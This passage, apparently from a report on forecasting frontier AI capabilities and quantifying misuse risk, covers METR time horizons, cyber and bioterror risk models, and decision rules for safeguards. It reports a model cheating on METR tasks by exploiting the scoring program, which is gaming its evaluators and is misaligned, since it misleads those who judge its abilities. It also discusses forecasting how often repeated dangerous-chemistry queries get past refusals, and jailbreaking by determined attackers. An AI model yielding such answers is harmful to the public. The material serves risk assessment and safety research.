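score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of the curve's shape. If each generation of models roughly triples the odds of success, scores might rise slowly at first, from 1% to 4% to 10%, and then climb to 25%, 50% and 75%. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities said to emerge suddenly follow such a curve. Using models that did only slightly better than chance, they could often predict where the steep part would begin.

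Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The predictions were accurate, but they were checked against at most two held-out models on each of the two agent benchmarks. In September 2024, they ran a stronger check by comparing the fitted formulas they had published that May with the results of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the supposedly sudden abilities held up.

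This method can't predict when a capability will arrive, because it needs the new model's scores on the easier benchmarks, but it can still save a developer time. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave curves similar to those from 47. An evaluator with an expensive new cyber test could therefore run it on a dozen existing models, then use a new model's scores on the easier benchmarks to estimate its cyber score within hours.

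Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, wanted dates. They worked in two steps:

rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The rating is a model's Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first line only to models that were the best of their time, and the second to all models. They compared this route with five others on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each route to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the root mean square error).

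| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

In both two-step versions, forecasts based on dates were more accurate than those based on estimated compute, perhaps because dates also reflect better algorithms. But with errors of 8 to 10 percentage points, a forecast of 65% can't establish whether a model will reach an indicative threshold of 70%. Some test periods also lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

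In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and that agents with a simple scaffold would score 54%. The 33-point gap comes from elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their own scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was only slightly too high. A model may have been unable to reach that forecast without memorising the expected answers. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 or so problems would limit a model that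 had not memorised the answers to about 84%, but the forecasters used a curve with a maximum of 100%.

Their other forecasts show that such a method can give little warning when data are scarce. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. With a range that wide, a developer can't tell whether its safeguards are already late or whether it has eight years to build them.

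### The length of task a model can do

Benchmark scores stop rising once a test is saturated, and 60% on one test can't be compared with 60% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon, a unit that avoids both problems. METR has since updated the results.

METR first times skilled people on each task. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

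chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value of h is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, since the chance is one half when t equals h. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

A model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and is reliable only on much shorter ones. With a 12-hour horizon and β equal to 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also stresses the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% horizon may be the relevant one for an attacker who can easily retry, but an attacker who would be caught after a single failure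 needs a success rate much closer to 99%.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have accelerated since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with a larger set of tasks, gave a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but only 89 days for models since 2024. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Later figures in Poleg's *Data Dashboard* are similar, at about 188 days for all models and 129 days for those since 2023.

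The forecast depends on which years the forecaster thinks are the best guide. A model's horizon must double log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, which is a month of work. The table gives the waiting time for this and two other targets.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a work week) | 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
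| 167 hours (a work month) | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 22 months | 30 months | 52 months |

Errors in the starting point matter less. If the model's true horizon is 6 or 24 hours rather than 12, every date in a column moves by one doubling time. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error that had inflated some recent horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction delays a forecast by about five or six weeks.

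The choice of tasks can move the dates further. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which puts a month-long horizon about 21 months away. On the new tasks it was 131 days, which puts it about 16 months away. Published error bands can omit this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to the same three targets, computes its bands by resampling the models 10,000 times and cautions that they exclude uncertainty about the tasks. It describes its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products.

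Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Models have struggled with some tasks that people do in moments, such as simple spatial reasoning, but can do some tasks in seconds that would take a person days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that human time predicts difficulty for models well overall, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling a time horizon within that range may therefore represent a different amount of progress from doubling it elsewhere.

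All the original tasks could also be scored automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. A 12-hour horizon on these tasks does not mean that a model could guide a novice through 12 hours of laboratory work.

### When the long tasks run out

Estimating a model's time horizon requires both shorter tasks that it usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged that even its enlarged task set was nearly saturated and that it needed still longer tasks. These are expensive because METR has to find experts and pay them for days or weeks of work to get a single measurement of how long a task takes a human.

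METR now treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable and leaves models above that level out of its trend. This is statistically sensible, but it makes the trend less useful for early warning. If the newest models were improving faster than the trend, they would be the first to exceed 16 hours, and the fitted line would exclude them.

Because there are few long tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on how METR scores a handful of runs. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated, and warned that the figures were not robust. Cheating means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. Counting such a run as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task without cheating, but counting it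 as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Until someone works out which figure is closest, a forecast that starts from this model is uncertain by the same amount. An evaluator could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks.

### Rare behaviour after release

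A model can also surprise its developer without improving, because a response too rare to appear in testing may appear after deployment. Evaluators might ask a model a thousand dangerous questions, while users send deployed models billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to predict from a small test whether a rare response would appear among many more queries.

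They start with the chance p that a particular query produces the behaviour if someone asks it repeatedly. Even when a model refuses every time in a test, p may be one in a million. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that flood engineers use to estimate rare water levels, suggests that among the riskiest queries

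log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ a × ψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. Among n queries, the riskiest should be near the point where the share is 1/n, so

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) turns the answer back into a probability.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the 10 riskiest each have a p of at least one in a million, and the single riskiest has a p of one in 10,000. Then a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5. The formula predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will have a p of 1.7%. An attacker who found that query and sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

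Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, including the harmless ones. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they give the developer false confidence.

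For most of these tests, the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to one exact harmful answer, which takes a single calculation. This undercounts harm because the model could word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each query at least 100 times and searched its replies for key words. The forecasts were still right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

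The tests extrapolated to at most about a thousand times the original sample size, and a real deployment would need a much longer extrapolation. The method also assumes that later queries resemble those in the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, so the forecast is more trustworthy for accidents among ordinary users than for determined attackers.

### How people's forecasts have turned out

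Experts who know all these trends still have to decide how far to trust them. In early 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. That January, a METR employee made forecasts of software engineering ability, and a month later called them "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

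Models had already begun to improve faster than the seven-month trend predicted. Starting from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, the trend implied about 3 hours 45 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks. Two models are too few to establish a new trend. But if AI is now speeding up AI research, as METR's work with Anthropic suggests, older trends will keep giving forecasts that are too low.

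By contrast, the experts and skilled forecasters whom Hong and colleagues surveyed about their laboratory trial overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help them.

### From a score to a dangerous ability

These errors suggest that forecasting a test score and forecasting a dangerous ability are separate problems. A developer can forecast a score from earlier models' scores and soon find out whether it was right. To forecast an ability, it also needs to know which score corresponds to the threshold, and the laboratory trial suggests that people's intuitions about this are poor.

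The second step can add as much uncertainty as the first. Suppose a developer thinks a model could automate a serious cyberattack once its horizon reaches between 40 and 167 hours. That range spans about two doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, even a perfect forecast of it would leave the date of the dangerous ability uncertain by about eight months. More data on past horizons would not reduce this uncertainty, but it might help to test today's models on realistic attacks and compare the results with their horizons.

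Defences also change, so a model with a given time horizon might break into many networks this year and fewer next year, once companies have fixed the flaws it exploits. For biology, the developer would need to forecast how well people learn from models, which time horizons don't measure. Estimating the chance of an actual epidemic would take a further step.

### Acting on a forecast

A developer should first use a forecast to decide when to test. If horizons double every 89 days, a developer that runs its full tests twice a year can expect a roughly fourfold increase from one round to the next, so it should test more often or lower its alert thresholds. It can also test a checkpoint from the part of a training run where the model is forecast to cross the capability threshold, as OpenAI's 2025 framework allows.

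It should also change when work on safeguards starts. OpenAI undertakes to begin once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal decision that it has. It requires extra safeguards for models forecast to become Critical. The framework does not define "likely", but a developer can work out a reasonable figure from the costs of being wrong. If each month of delay or extra exposure costs about the same as the last, the cheapest plan accepts a chance of being late equal to

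cost of a month too early / (cost of a month too early + cost of a month too late)

If an extra month of running safeguards costs $1 million and a month without them causes an expected $9 million in harm, the developer should accept a 10% chance of introducing them too late.

Suppose the developer treats the month-long horizon as its threshold and needs nine months to build its safeguards. If it planned around the middle forecast of 15 months, it would start building in six months. But if the faster trend continued, a model would cross the threshold in 11 months, four months before the safeguards were finished. The developer should therefore start within two months if it gives the 11-month forecast more than a 10% chance of being right.

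A forecast that a model will stay below a threshold is a weaker reason to act. It can justify spending less on safeguards for now, but the developer still has to test the finished model, because recent forecasts of horizons have erred on the low side and a new training technique could break the trend without warning. If the model scores 15 points above the forecast, the developer knows that something has changed and can look for the cause before release.

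Developers need a record of their past forecasts to know how much margin to add to new ones. In 2023, OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before each large training run, and hoped other developers would do the same. If a company published such predictions for its dangerous-capability tests and they were repeatedly 10 points too low, outsiders could add 10 points to its next prediction.

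## Estimating the probability and size of harm

The harm to expect from a model depends on attackers, safeguards and victims as well as on what the model can do, so even a perfect forecast of its capabilities would not be enough to estimate that harm. Safety frameworks still base their limits on capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that a developer that never estimates risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether the reduction is enough. The paper estimates the risk from AI-assisted hacking using a six-step method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025).

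### The basic calculation

When people cause harm deliberately, the expected harm per year is

expected harm = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of people or groups who try, A is how often each tries in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage when one does. A developer can work this out once for a world without the model and once for a world with it. The table does so with invented figures for ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

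| | Without the model | With the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 times |

None of the four factors rises by more than 60%, but the increases together make the expected harm 3.6 times as large. An uplift trial could measure the change in the chance of success, but not the changes in the other three.

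The table assumes every group has full use of the model. If only one group in five could get past the safeguards, and the rest carried on as before, the model would add about $10 million a year instead of $52 million. Murray and colleagues say the calculation should include such a factor, but they leave it out because determined attackers could still jailbreak the leading models.

Comparing harm against a baseline without AI works less well when the harm comes from a model that escapes human control, because that harm cannot happen without AI.

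### Modelling a cyberattack in six steps

The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios, then remove those that are unrealistic, rare or redundant, leaving nine. In the simplest, an amateur tricks a small company into paying an invoice to the wrong account. In the most sophisticated, a state steals secrets. To see whether AI helps attackers take on bigger victims, the researchers include two pairs of scenarios that differ only in the size of the target.

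In the second step, they divide each attack into stages, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK that lists 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of getting through a stage after succeeding at the one before. Take an attack with nine stages that work 95% of the time and one that works 10% of the time. It succeeds about 6% of the time. A model that made the nine easy stages perfect would raise this only to 10%, while one that raised the hard stage to 50% would bring it to about 32%. A test of the easy stages could therefore show large gains that hardly matter.

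The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, mostly from figures that are two or three years old and so predate criminals' wide use of AI. The data are poor, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. An outside expert reviewed each model. To test whether such reviews work, the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and does not show that the original probabilities were right.

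For the fourth step, they need something measurable that tracks AI capability. They considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, often rejecting the others because the questions were multiple-choice or because another AI marked the answers. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

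The fifth step links the benchmarks to the factors in the calculation. No data exist for this, so the researchers ask experts. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if it had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

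Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert makes 50 sets of estimates per round. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts completed only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts.

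In the last step, a computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of yearly losses. Each time, it takes all the values from the same expert, because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and mixing that person's answers with a sceptic's would hide how much the two disagree.

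### What the cyber models found

With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further in a hypothetical case where AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. The most important of the four factors behind the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The ransomware models showed no clear sign that AI let criminals move on to larger companies, while the models of attacks on infrastructure showed some sign that it let state-backed groups move on to larger targets.

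The largest increase at that level of AI was in amateur phishing. The benchmarks support this result least, because neither tests whether a model can write a convincing email. The simulated experts based their estimates mostly on prior knowledge about AI and phishing rather than on the benchmark score.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculate an average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

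average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the baseline runs from 1 to 100 with a best guess of 10, the average is 23.5. If the estimate with AI runs from 5 to 20 with a best guess of 11, the average is 11.5. The best guess is higher, but the average is about half as large because the second range leaves out the extreme cases. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

Human and simulated experts both completed only one of the nine scenarios, on ransomware. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts, who may have seriously underestimated the increase. One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated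 experts' estimates for implausible values. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They also leave out improvements in defence, and they warn that rare, very costly attacks probably make the true average higher than their estimates.

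### Asking experts about an epidemic

Biological attacks are too rare to provide a baseline like the one for ransomware, but researchers can still ask people with relevant knowledge to estimate the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises estimates made in 2025 by 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) of the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

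They gave one unconditional forecast and others conditional on 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. The table shows some of the median expert's answers, along with the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years if the yearly probability stayed the same.

| Condition | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
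| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. In the last row, the safeguards include keeping the most capable models' weights private, and a law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, presents the two findings side by side, so readers could conclude that the yearly risk had already reached 1.5%.

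One reason to doubt this is that the experts gave a higher risk for AI that does well on a written test than for AI that enables half of non-experts to make a virus, although the second is much closer to an attack. They may have raised their forecast because they took early success on the test as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than they expected. If so, the 1.5% figure partly reflects other capabilities that AI did not yet have.

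*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey, conducted after o3 had surpassed the virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median forecast was still 0.3%, although this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two medians are not strictly comparable because the participants were different, but there is no sign of a fivefold jump.

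The same people had overestimated how well novices would do in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The virologists overestimated the most, expecting 40% of the novices with AI to succeed, when about 5% did. The superforecasters expected 16%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

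Participants thought that laboratory skill mattered. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the forecast risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles and many outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI.

### Building the estimate from parts

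Breaking a risk estimate into parts shows assumptions that a single probability does not. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. It estimates how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would get past the authorities, how many would try in a year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

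In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it helps attackers write satisfactory operational plans. The table gives the central estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Without this AI | With this AI, no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

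Most of the increase comes from people with moderate training. Righetti assumes that AI raises the share who could make a virus from 20% to 40% among the roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and from 1% to 11% among the roughly 20 million with science degrees. Righetti also assumes that the share of capable people who would try doubles. Attempts by people with science degrees then rise from about one every 170 years to one every eight, before subtracting those the authorities stop.

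Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave their own estimates. The medians were 0.1% a year without the AI and 0.6% with it. These medians agree well with Righetti's estimates and fairly well with the Institute's survey, but the three sources are not independent, because Righetti used survey data as an input and the Institute helped run the reviewers' survey.

The overlap between the intervals with and without AI does not mean AI might make no difference, because both estimates depend equally on how many people want to start an epidemic, which nobody knows. The ratio between the two probabilities is more reliable than either one. If Righetti has overestimated the number of such people by a factor of ten, both probabilities are ten times too high, but AI still multiplies the risk by about seven.

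Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That comparison is loose because OpenAI's definition describes how bad a single outcome has to be, while Righetti's figure is an average over many possible years, nearly all of them with no deaths.

One advantage of the scenario is that researchers could test part of it. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 85 people per group to detect a rise from 1% to 11%, roughly as many as Hong and colleagues had. The trial would have to use a harmless proxy for influenza.

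### How the uncertainty multiplies

Suppose a developer knows each of the four factors in the basic calculation only to within a factor of ten, meaning that the top of each 90% interval is ten times the bottom. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, so the uncertainty in the answer will be less than ten thousandfold (10 × 10 × 10 × 10). It would be that large only if all four errors went in the same direction.

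To work out how much, assume that each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let w be the base-10 logarithm of the top of an interval divided by the bottom, so that a tenfold interval has a w of 1. The widths combine as

w(total) = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)

If the expected harm is the product of four independent, lognormally distributed factors, each with a 90% interval that spans a factor of 10, then its own 90% interval spans √4 = 2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. An estimate of $100 million a year would have an interval from $10 million to $1 billion.

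The same formula can be used to estimate how much better measurement would narrow the result. If the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of 100 and each of the other three inputs by a factor of ten, the result spans about 440-fold. A perfect uplift trial that settled the chance of success would narrow this only to about 280-fold, while learning the exact number of attackers would narrow it to about 54-fold. Developers put most of their effort into testing the model, but intelligence agencies and police may know more about the number of attackers, the largest source of uncertainty in this example.

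When an estimate of harm has a wide interval, its average can also be well above its median. For a lognormal quantity whose 90% interval spans a hundredfold, the average is about 2.7 times the median, because a few very bad possibilities pull it up. Righetti's interval for deaths with AI spans about 250-fold. If 14,000 is the median of a roughly lognormal distribution, the average would be about four times as high. A developer comparing expected harm with the cost of safeguards needs the average.

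Independence is a strong assumption, because more people would probably attempt attacks if attacks became more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores this link, so the true range could be wider than the calculated one.

### Limits on risk in other industries

Other industries with rare disasters set numerical limits on risk. US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal in 1986 that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. It also aims for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

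The best-known proposal for AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), is more cautious. It argues that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. It also argues that regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit on risk. Murray and colleagues go further and hope that risk models will support direct claims, such as 90% confidence that a model above a certain score would cause more than $1 billion of damage a year.

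For example, a regulator might decide that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic. Righetti's scenario adds about 0.85 points, so safeguards would have to prevent about 88% of the increase. The experts in the Institute's survey thought that safeguards and screening of DNA orders would together prevent about 89% of the increase they were asked about. The same percentage reduction in Righetti's scenario would just meet the limit. But AI developers do not control DNA screening, so they could not promise this result by themselves.

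The regulator would also have to decide what the limit applies to. An airline fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at the permitted failure rate would lose an aircraft this way about once in 20 years. If ten AI companies were each allowed to add 0.1 points, the total could reach one point, several times the experts' baseline. If three of them released equally helpful models, a terrorist would need only one, so it is unclear how much of the risk to attribute to each.

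*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies unresolved problems at several stages of risk management, including estimating likelihood and deciding what risk to accept. Developers often describe likelihood in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models described that risk as very low but not completely negligible. One reader might take this to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another a 1 in 100,000 chance. Both would probably agree with the description, but they would want very different safeguards.

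### Whether the numbers are worth having

Numbers would at least let experts see exactly where they disagree and argue about that. This is Murray and colleagues' main defence of publishing figures they don't fully trust. With Righetti's calculation, someone who finds a 1% yearly risk absurd can look through the factors and say, for example, that far fewer graduates would ever try.

Supporters also point out that nuclear regulators had to start from judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the regulators' use of expert estimates as a precedent. The precedent is only partial, because engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, and terrorists and criminals, unlike pumps and valves, change their behaviour in response to new safeguards.

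The main objection to these methods is that putting a number on a guess makes it look like a measurement. Righetti describes a long debate about whether such methods suit terrorism at all, and notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn in 2006 and Mueller in 2009, reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. In the survey of 77 forecasters, the middle half of the answers about an outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that the median of 0.3% does not show. The range narrowed in the second round, but the participants had seen one another's forecasts by then and may have been following the group.

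A company under commercial pressure could also misuse such a risk model. If the estimate came out just above a limit, the company could slightly lower the assumed number of attackers, and no outsider could prove the new number wrong. It could misuse a rating such as "low" just as easily, but a published calculation would at least let critics see which number had changed.

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong than words like "significantly", but epidemics are so rare that numbers hardly help. If 2028 passes without one, that would be unsurprising whether the annual risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. It would take about 250 years in a row without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

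The argument works much better for cybercrime, because there are enough attacks each year to compare with a forecast. If a model predicts that AI will raise ransomware losses tenfold and they stay level, something in the model is wrong. Forecasters who registered such predictions and checked the results would have some evidence of how far to trust the same methods on rarer disasters. Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios could be a start, if someone repeated the estimates with human experts and checked them against each year's losses.

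## Deciding when the evidence is inconclusive

A developer has to decide what to do with a model long before anyone can check the developer's estimate of the risk, and often before test results show whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as did OpenAI with Astra in 2026. Both companies began treating their models as dangerous while they were still unsure.

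### Below, above or not ruled out

Suppose evaluators agree that a model is dangerous if it succeeds in at least 20% of realistic attacks. The table shows what they could conclude from three possible results.

| Successful runs | 95% interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 0.2–7% | Below the threshold |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Not ruled out |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% | Above the threshold |

One success in 10 runs would be inconclusive, because the confidence interval for the model's true success rate would reach 45%. Evaluators also have to allow for weak elicitation and for the gap between a proxy task and a real attack, and no formula gives an interval for either.

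OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the Safety Advisory Group ask for a deep dive when it is unsure whether a model is over a threshold, but doesn't specify what happens if the deep dive is inconclusive. A year later, OpenAI said in its Frontier Governance Framework that it sometimes treats the model as over the threshold in such cases.

Requiring a developer to rule out danger before it goes without safeguards gives it a reason to improve its tests, because bad tests would leave it with safeguards it may not need. If the developer could instead assume that a model is safe until tests show otherwise, it could avoid safeguards by testing badly.

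"Not ruled out" can describe a model that almost completed an attack as well as one that nobody has tested. If that finding were enough to require safeguards, every new model would need all of them. To use the finding in a decision, a developer needs some idea of how likely the model is to be over the threshold.

### A 2% rule

Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, it wastes an amount C. If it releases a dangerous model without them, the expected harm is 50 times as large. The expected costs are

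with safeguards: (1 − p) × C

without safeguards: p × 50C

Adding safeguards has the lower expected loss when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51 (about 2%). A developer that is 97% sure its model is harmless (p = 3%) should still add them.

After a test, p, the probability that the model is dangerous, depends on both the result and what the developer believed beforehand. Suppose the developer starts with p at 10% and uses a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If the test flags the model, p rises to 33%, so the model is probably safe but still needs safeguards. If the test does not flag it, p falls to 1.4% and the developer can omit the safeguards. A colleague who started at 20% would still be at 3% after the test failed to flag the model, and would add the safeguards.

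The rule makes these choices look more objective than they are, because nobody has measured p. Two careful evaluators could estimate p at 1% and 4%, and the rule would then lead them to opposite decisions.

The ratio of 50 also depends on whose losses are counted. A company pays for its safeguards, but other people suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. If the company counted only a tenth of that harm, its ratio would be 5, and it would add safeguards only when the chance of danger was above 17%. It would then release an unprotected model that had a 10% chance of being dangerous, even if it had estimated every number honestly.

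The calculation assumes that the safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only half of the harm, the cutoff would rise to nearly 4%. By this reasoning, less effective safeguards should be used less often. That is correct if the only choice is whether to use them, but a developer with weak safeguards should be asking whether to release the model at all.

Finally, the cutoff depends on how the developer would respond to the danger. Suppose halting development costs 20 times as much as adding safeguards. If missing a dangerous model still costs 50C, a halt is worthwhile only when p is above 29%, so the same doubt can justify filtering dangerous questions but not halting development. If the harm is also 20 times as large, the cutoff for a halt falls back to 2%. OpenAI roughly follows this pattern in its thresholds, reserving a halt for Critical models, whose possible harms are worse.

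### Claude Opus 4 and the zone of ambiguity

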